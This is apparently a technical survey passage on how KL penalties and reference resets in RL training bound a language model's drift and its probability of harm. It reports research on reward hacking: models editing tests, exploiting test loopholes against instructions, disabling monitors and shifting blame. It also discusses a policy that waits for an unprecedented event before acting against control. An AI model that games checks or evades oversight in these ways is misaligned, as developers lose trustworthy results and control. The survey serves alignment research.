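Right-or-wrong rewards also rule out collapse through near misses. When every passing response earns 1 and every other response earns 0, an exact update without a penalty raises the log-weight of each right response and lowers that of each wrong one, so the total probability of a right answer can only grow. This kind of collapse requires graded rewards, such as partial credit for passing some of the tests, points for format, or scores from a judge. A real network trained with a verifier can still lose right answers because of sampling noise or interference between prompts, but Theorem 2.1 excludes both by assumption.

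### Approximate Policy Mirror Descent

Huang and colleagues' remedy is a template they call Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). It repeats two steps:

1. Make the current policy the reference.
2. Train with a strong KL penalty until the policy is close to the optimum for that reference.

An exact phase adds r/β to the log-weight of every response, however rare. A therefore gains on B in every phase, as the last three rows of the example's table show. With β = 1.28 and a fixed reference, the policy could not improve beyond the result in the first of those rows, where the average reward is 0.47, but resetting the reference lets it keep improving.

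As B grows within a phase, the penalty takes effect and slows its further growth, which gives A time to catch up before the next reset.

Huang and colleagues used this example to compare fixed and moving references. With a fixed reference, they set β to about 0.042, close to the largest value whose optimum meets the target. The average reward took 7,364 updates to reach 0.99, compared with 2,911 when they set β to 1.28 and reset the reference every 100 updates. The composition rule predicts that exact phases would reach the target in the 30th phase, which is the phase that contains update 2,911.

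Resetting every 10 updates was faster still, taking 520 updates in total. That is 52 phases, each of which made less progress than an exact phase but took a tenth as many updates. The team also tried resetting every 1, 5 and 50 updates, and all three were slower. Resetting after every update is equivalent to having no penalty, so the best interval in this example lay between having no penalty and solving each phase fully.

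For exact phases, the gap between the policy's average reward and the highest possible one satisfies

gap after k phases ≤ β · log C / k

where C is the starting model's coverage. Theorem 3.1 extends this to phases that training solves only approximately. It requires the policy at the end of each phase to lie within

1 / ( 64 · C · k² · (1 + log k) )

nats of that phase's optimum. The gap is then at most β · log(2C)/k. In addition, on a share of prompts of at least

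1 − 1 / ( 2√(1 + log k) )

every policy along the way keeps at least half of the starting model's chance of an optimal response.

With C = 10, β = 1 and a target gap of 0.1, the theorem requires 30 phases, since log 20 is about 3.0. A starting model with ten times worse coverage would need only 23 more. Doubling β doubles the number of phases but makes each one easier to solve. The bound is conservative because it must hold for every possible reward. With right-or-wrong rewards and a 10% success rate on every prompt, five exact phases reduce the gap to 0.06.

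With 30 phases, the coverage guarantee applies to at least 76% of prompts and may not hold for the rest. It also requires extreme accuracy, about 0.0000004 nats for a whole response. The theorem shows that this accuracy is sufficient but does not show that it is necessary, and the run with a reset every 10 updates did well with phases it had only partly solved.

### Versions of PPO, GRPO and Kimi's method

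Huang and colleagues then ask how many updates and samples it takes to solve the phases accurately enough. Their first version of PPO drops clipping and penalizes distance from the policy that generated the current batch, which therefore serves as the reference policy. With a suitably strong penalty, the number of updates grows no faster than about C/ε³, where ε is the allowed error, so halving ε raises the bound about eightfold. REINFORCE with a fixed reference can need exponentially more updates.

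The second version adds clipping, which limits how much a few responses with very large probability ratios can distort an estimate made from a finite batch. The penalty instead determines how far away each phase's optimum is, and so how hard that phase is to solve. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question, and an important one for DAPO and the many recipes that adopted its objective.

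Kimi's squared-error method also fits the template. A stronger penalty (a larger β) reduces the bias from using the group's average reward in place of the exact constant. For a problem the model solves 25% of the time, the exact constant is 0.357 at β = 1 and 0.260 at β = 10, while the average reward is 0.25 in both cases. The version of the method that Huang and colleagues analyze therefore needs a larger β as the target error shrinks, and its bound on updates is slightly worse, at about C^1.25/ε^3.5.

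Sampling fresh responses from the current policy does not reset the reference policy. Online versions of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, sample from the current policy but still compare its probabilities with those of the starting model. They have the same optimum as training with a fixed-reference penalty, and Huang and colleagues expect them to be prone to the same collapse.

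### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Theorem 3.1 applies to any kind of policy, but it assumes that training solves each phase. The full guarantees, which account for the number of updates and samples, mostly assume a much simpler policy than a real network. Its log-weights and the reward are both linear combinations of the same fixed features of the whole response. This resembles training only the last layer of a model. Huang and colleagues also treat each response as a single choice and leave out tasks with many rounds of interaction.

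The linear assumption guarantees that the policy can represent the exact optimum of every phase, and that optimum can be close to the reference policy. A real network may instead have to learn general habits that change thousands of tokens. By the composition rule, k phases at β = 1 act like one phase at β = 1/k, so a reward gain of at most 1 can offset a divergence of at most k nats. A habit that moves the policy 488 nats, as in the earlier example of long reasoning, would need roughly 488 phases or more. The 30 phases in the worked example could therefore be far too few for long responses, even for a starting model with the same coverage.

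"Optimal" in these theorems means optimal according to the reward used in training. If a verifier accepts edited tests, editing the tests counts as an optimal response, and the coverage guarantee protects the policy's probability of editing them.

Coverage also doesn't depend on which optimal responses the policy writes. A policy that produces only correct but garbled answers has C = 1, the best possible value. Honesty, refusals and readability affect coverage only as far as the reward scores them, so a policy can keep perfect coverage while losing all the behavior that a KL anchor was meant to preserve.

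Within these limits, the theory favors strong regularization towards a moving reference over both a fixed anchor and no penalty. Current recipes with occasional resets only partly match this because their penalties are much weaker. The worked example uses β = 1 with rewards between 0 and 1, while DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero and NVIDIA used 0.0001. At β = 0.001, the exact optimum of a single phase would make a correct answer practically certain even if the reference gave it only one time in a million. A penalty that weak does not keep the optimum near the reference, so how far the policy moves in each phase depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of updates before the next reset.

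## What soft-optimization safety arguments lose

Soft optimization means improving a score while limiting departure from a trusted distribution, instead of maximizing the score outright. The case for its safety runs as follows:

1. The trusted distribution rarely does serious harm.
2. The optimized policy stays within a known distance of that distribution.
3. So the optimized policy rarely does serious harm.

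This argument is attractive because nobody has to list the harms in advance. For example, a reward may leave out honesty, but a policy that stays close enough to an honest model will still be mostly honest. How close it must stay depends on how rare the harm was in the original model and on how the developer measures distance.

Testing can provide only limited support for premise 1. If a developer samples n responses and finds no harmful ones, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one in a million responses is harmful therefore takes about three million clean responses, and the test must be able to detect the harm.

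### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalized the argument for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal, called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities those actions had in the base distribution.

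The top fraction has a total probability of q under the base distribution, so rescaling it to 1 multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If the base distribution does harm with probability h, the quantilizer does harm with probability at most h/q. With q = 0.01, a one-in-a-million harm becomes at worst a one-in-10,000 harm. Expected harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/q, however severe the worst outcomes are.

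Returning the best of N responses sampled from a language model has a similar limit. A response can be returned only if it is sampled, so it is at most N times as likely to be returned as it is to appear in a single sample.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. It also assumes that the part of the designer's utility missing from the utility function is always a loss, which is how *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's original setting. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

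Repetition can compound the increase in risk. Suppose a programming agent does harm only if it makes three particular changes in three separate sessions. Each change has a base probability of 1%, so the probability of all three is one in a million. An agent that quantilizes each session separately with q = 0.1 may make each change 10% of the time. The probability of all three is then one in a thousand, a thousandfold increase rather than a tenfold one.

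### From KL divergence to a probability of harm

A limit on KL divergence also gives a limit on harm. Sort all responses into harmful and harmless. Let h be the probability of a harmful response under the reference policy and h′ its probability under the optimized policy. Sorting responses into two groups can hide differences between the policies but cannot create any. If the policies are at most K nats apart, then

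K ≥ h′ log( h′/h ) + (1 − h′) log( (1 − h′)/(1 − h) )

The right-hand side equals

h′ log( 1/h ) + (1 − h′) log( 1/(1 − h) ) − (entropy of the harmful-or-harmless split)

The middle term is never negative, and a two-way split has an entropy of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Dropping the middle term and rearranging gives

h′ ≤ ( K + log 2 ) / log( 1/h )

For a one-in-a-million harm, log(1/h) is 13.8. At K = 2 nats, the formula limits the new probability of harm to about 0.2. When K exceeds about 13.1 nats, the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Solving the original inequality exactly gives slightly tighter limits, shown here beside those for a quantilizer that has moved the same distance.

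| Distance from base, nats | Worst case under a KL limit | Worst case for a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.0007% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is log(1/q) nats, so at 2 nats it makes no response more than 7.4 times as likely. A KL limit of 2 nats restricts only the average log-probability ratio, so a policy can satisfy it while making harmful responses about 180,000 times as likely, if it changes little else.

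These figures assume the usual order of arguments, KL(π, ref). As explained earlier, GRPO's k3 estimate in the loss behaves more like a penalty on KL(ref, π). When that divergence is K nats, the probability of any rare harm can reach about 1 − exp(−K). At 2 nats this is 86%, whether the reference policy does the harm once in a million responses or once in a trillion.

### How far a given coefficient lets the policy move

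The penalty coefficient β sets a ceiling on the distance. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that training leaves the policy with a penalized score at least as high as the starting model's. The starting model pays no penalty, so

average reward of π − β · KL(π, ref) ≥ average reward of ref

Rearranging gives

KL(π, ref) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β ≤ 1/β

The ceiling is 25 nats at β = 0.04, 1,000 nats at the 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and 10,000 nats at NVIDIA's 0.0001. A policy that always does a harm the reference policy does one time in a million is only 13.8 nats from the reference. The formal guarantee for reasoning models was therefore already empty with the penalty in place, and removing the penalty took away no protection that this argument could prove.

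The soft-optimization safety argument also did not cover most training from human feedback. InstructGPT's best KL coefficients, 0.01 to 0.02, allowed 50 to 100 nats of KL divergence for each point of reward gained. Even the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set for short, cheerful continuations leaves a worst case of 76%.

A useful guarantee would require a far stronger penalty. Keeping a harm that had a one-in-a-million chance before training below 1% in the worst case requires a distance under 0.082 nats, which the ceiling guarantees only if β is at least 12. With β that high, the optimal policy raises the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by at most about 9%.

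A policy's actual drift can be much smaller than the ceiling its objective sets. In the run by Jiao and colleagues without a penalty, the policy drifted about 66 nats over a 1,000-token solution. Their run with β = 0.001 had nearly the same measured effects, although its ceiling was 1,000 nats. Actual drift was thus far below what the objective permitted, but still about five times the 13.8 nats at which the bound for a one-in-a-million harm no longer rules anything out. At 0.066 nats per token, a policy reaches 13.8 nats in about 210 tokens.

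A vacuous bound does not mean the policy has become harmful. Most of those 66 nats may come from harmless changes in how the model lays out its reasoning. The bound has to cover the most harmful policy at that KL divergence, because KL divergence measures only how much the policy changed.

### A limit that survives a very weak penalty

For right-or-wrong rewards, the exact penalized optimum is much safer than the 1/β ceiling suggests. Let p be the probability that the reference policy answers a prompt correctly. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct. This conditioning multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1/p. For any β above zero, the factor is less than 1/p. A harm with probability h under the reference policy therefore has probability at most h/p at the optimum.

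This is the quantilizer's guarantee with q = p. The conditioned policy is a quantilizer that ranks correct responses above wrong ones and samples from the correct ones.

If the model answers correctly one time in five, the probability of harm can increase at most fivefold. If it answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, that probability can rise from one in a million to one in 1,000. When harm has the same probability h on every prompt, the average limit is h times C, the coverage measure of Huang and colleagues. Poor coverage therefore weakens the safety guarantee and also slows learning.

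With a faulty verifier, p must include everything the verifier accepts. The limit still holds, but it may rule out very little. In the earlier example of a hard problem that the reference policy rarely solves legitimately, h/p is 91%.

Real training does not guarantee this limit, even with a correct verifier. In the earlier example with four responses, the reference policy was right 40% of the time, so no response should have become more than 2.5 times as likely. Under the simple update rule from Li, Pandey and Chen, the short solution rose from 27% to about 92%, a 3.4-fold increase. That response was harmless, and the rarer ones became less likely relative to it, but ordinary training still exceeded the limit even though every response had its own parameter.

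A network that shares parameters between prompts can break the per-prompt limit in more worrying ways. A habit that earns reward on many problems may spread to prompts where it was extremely rare. The limit doesn't account for what the model learned on other prompts, and it doesn't cover prompts outside the training set.

A weak penalty hardly discourages such violations. Suppose a harmful response goes from one in a million responses to 1% of them. This adds about 0.082 nats to the KL divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.00008 at β = 0.001. One extra right answer in every 12,000 problems would offset that.

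### A small anchor, no anchor and repeated resets

We can compare the three ways of training by following a harmful response that the starting model writes once in a million times and that the verifier accepts.

With a fixed anchor at β = 0.001, the response can grow to half of all responses with a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, a penalty of only 0.006 in reward. Any habit that makes the response this common as a side effect but raises accuracy by one percentage point therefore gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Where the response doesn't affect the reward, the penalty still pulls the model slightly towards the starting model in every update that samples the response. This pull can matter over thousands of updates, particularly against changes that arise from noise.

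Without an anchor, the objective neither penalizes the same growth nor reverses it. The learning rate, the length of the run and the use of fresh samples still limit how far the policy moves, but they also limit the fixed-anchor run. The formal difference between the two runs is therefore the penalty of 0.006 and the small pull toward the anchor.

After the first reset, the "trusted" distribution is a model already optimized for the reward. The evidence for premise 1 came from tests of the starting model, so it does not necessarily apply to this new reference.

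The changes also multiply across phases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training schedule had 26 phases. If the odds of the harmful response rose 1.7-fold in each, they would go from one in a million to about even, though the change would add less than 0.04 nats to the divergence in any phase.

A limit on each phase does not prevent this kind of growth. Suppose that no phase may move the policy more than 0.1 nats and that each phase spends all of it on the harmful response:

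| Phases | Largest possible share of harmful responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 6 | 86% |
| 7 | 98% |

The seven movements sum to 0.7 nats, but a single phase with a limit of 0.7 nats could raise the share only to 6.9%. After seven phases the policy is 13.5 nats from the starting model. No one would deliberately use the limits this way, so the table shows what the per-phase limits allow, not what is likely to happen.

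Real phases are not exact. If they were, they would avoid the problem, because by the composition rule the limit of h/p would still hold for right-or-wrong rewards after any number of phases.

| | Fixed anchor, β = 0.001 | No anchor | Resets, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on distance from the starting model | 1,000 nats | None | None for the whole run |
| Pull towards the starting model | Weak but lasting | None | None after the first reset |
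| Limit on harm at the exact optimum, right-or-wrong reward | h/p | None, because many policies are optimal | h/p |
| Distance the penalty measures | From the starting model | None | From the latest reference |

A developer could restore premise 1 by testing each new reference as thoroughly as the starting model. The argument would then start again with a new value of h. For R1-Zero's schedule, this would mean 25 more rounds of tests, each requiring about three million clean responses if the standard is one in a million. Training might also have changed the model in ways the original tests were not designed to find.

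Resets also conflict with the purpose of soft optimization. A quantilizer stops short of the highest score, on the theory that the highest-scoring actions are the most likely to exploit an error in the score. Huang and colleagues, however, recommend resets because a series of small, strongly penalized steps can still reach the global optimum. This is useful if the reward is right, but if it is wrong, strong regularization within each phase won't stop the policy from eventually maximizing the wrong objective.

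### Anchoring to an imitation

Some researchers doubted KL anchors well before developers began dropping them from reasoning recipes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference policy is usually not the trusted one. The people whose writing a model learned from may be trustworthy, but the reference policy only predicts what they would write.

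Training a predictor well makes KL(people, model) small, but it does not make KL(model, people) small, so a policy close to the model can be infinitely far from the people. For example, suppose people never take some action, and the model, being slightly unsure, gives it a probability of 0.1%. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

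Cohen and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is largest in situations without precedent, where it matters most. They study an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E and then predicts behavior that maximizes the reward. If E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the predictor must still give some weight to the longer one.

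An optimized policy can wait for E and then act on that hypothesis. Its total divergence from the predictor depends mainly on how many extra bits the longer program needs, at 0.69 nats per bit. If the switch takes 300 bits to describe, the total divergence is at most about 208 nats, however long the policy runs. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

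Another experiment tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model that had only been pretrained. One copy played a teacher in a written conversation and another played the student. The teacher was rewarded when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and its KL divergence from the base model was strictly limited to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Breaking off the normal conversation used much of the allowance at the start, but staying silent after that used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher went silent only part of the time. A language model judge preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and in 85% with the 10-nat version.

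In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. A policy can diverge sharply once to change course and then follow the new course for thousands of tokens with little further divergence, so the average can be as small as 0.066 nats per token even though the policy's behavior has changed.

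The theory concerns a predictor that no computer could run, and the experiment tests only part of it. The theory relies on a behavior being simple because it maximizes the reward, whereas silence in the experiment was simple for another reason. The experiment is better evidence that a strict KL limit can permit a bad policy than that an advanced system would use the limit to escape control.

Cohen and colleagues do not recommend removing the anchor. They prove that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because only reward-maximizing actions would then gain probability, even if the reference imitated people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that any action with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability after training.

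The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted people. With the remaining probability, it asks for help. If one of those hypotheses is true, the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so any policy within K nats of the reference is guaranteed to be within K nats of the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model, and such a policy may have to ask for help often at first.

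### Unbounded rewards and overoptimization

A different objection concerns rewards with no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) separates the reward into the true value of a response and an error. It shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it.

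Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them in 1% of responses has an average reward at least about 10 points higher, with a KL divergence of 0.082 nats from the reference. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, it gains about as much with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. In both cases, at least 99% of its responses are no better or worse than before.

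Light-tailed errors do not allow this, because the extra reward for rare responses is too small to offset the KL penalty for favoring them. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy becomes more and more useful as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

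A search for heavy tails in two open reward models found scores mostly consistent with light ones. One test was a search for text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would rate as highly as possible. Making the policy produce the best result 1% of the time would have moved it about 13 nats from the reference policy and raised its average reward by less than 0.03.

This objection largely disappears when a verifier gives rewards of 0 or 1, because rare outputs cannot raise the average reward much if no score exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues' own remedy, a bounded reward, implies the same. In this respect, the developers who dropped the KL anchor had moved to a safer kind of reward.

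But the same mathematics applies to the harm a response causes, which a verifier does not bound. If a few very rare responses would be disastrous enough, a policy can have much higher expected harm than the reference policy even when the KL divergence between them is almost zero. A quantilizer avoids this weakness because it limits how much any response's probability can rise, and therefore how much expected harm can rise.

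Older experiments also raised doubts about what the KL penalty contributes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained policies against imperfect copies of it. True quality first rose and then fell as policies moved away from their starting point. At a given distance, a policy trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the imperfect model than one trained without it, but was not measurably better by the true standard.

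*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and a and b for fitted constants, the gain is

d · ( a − b log d )

The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The penalty may have protected these policies mainly by keeping them from passing the peak, and a developer who knew where the peak was could do the same by stopping training there. Either method helps only if someone can measure true quality well enough to find the peak.

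### Anchoring against misaligned generalization

The best recent evidence for anchoring to a safe model comes from supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They call this emergent misalignment.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly bad answers in four fields. Some runs added a KL penalty towards the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1. A language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to questions from the training field. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

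| Bad training examples | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misalignment on general questions, even though it acted only on the training examples. In this case, anchoring on a narrow set of prompts protected behavior on others, which is more encouraging than the mixed results on forgetting described earlier. The figures come from single runs, but the effect was similar in all four fields.

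The penalty also reduced what the model learned from the examples. In another test, the model solved algebra problems with swapped operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while the model trained with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen very little of. The algebra task resembles the case developers worry about when they use an anchor in reasoning training, because it requires behavior that the original model would almost never produce.

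Kaczér and colleagues got better overall results by mixing in ordinary, well-behaved examples. They chose examples to which a deliberately misaligned model assigned much lower probability than the original model did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% such data removed about 94% of the general misalignment while still allowing the model to learn the narrow task.

Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, help explain why the penalty works. A model can fit the bad examples by learning to misbehave in general or only in their field. Ordinary training tends to find the general solution because it fits the examples better and is more stable. Adding a KL loss makes the model learn the narrow solution instead.

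The protection may not last, however. Kaczér and colleagues, citing the same work, also report that the misalignment spread to other fields after only a little more training without the penalty. This is a reason to be cautious about recipes that use an anchor early in training and then remove it. A reset is a milder change, but it also gives up the pull towards the original model.

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues ran one small GRPO experiment, on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1. They measured only accuracy, so they did not test whether the penalty prevented misalignment in that experiment.

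Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, came closer to such a test at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. They described the loopholes in the instructions and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the KL penalty weights tried (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02).

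Cheating sometimes led to misbehavior elsewhere, mainly in tests where the model could disable a monitor or shift blame to a colleague. The average misbehavior rate over six evaluations stayed low, even in the runs the team singled out for the worst behavior. In those runs, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.0% without a KL penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.4% without one. In a wider set of runs, a weaker penalty made the larger model learn to cheat faster, and the team came to expect somewhat more misalignment without a penalty. In a June 2026 follow-up, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that the penalty made written reasoning a less faithful account of the cheating. They also found that misalignment was higher whenever the reasoning stayed faithful, with or without the penalty.

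The penalty's failure to stop the cheating fits the earlier calculations. The team had removed the easy problems, so honest success was rare, and passing the tests earned 4 points. For a model that initially cheats in 1% of its responses, the penalty for always cheating would be only 0.09 points at β = 0.02. To outweigh the reward for cheating, β would have to be nearly 0.9, and a penalty that strong would also suppress most of the honest solutions that the starting model rarely finds.
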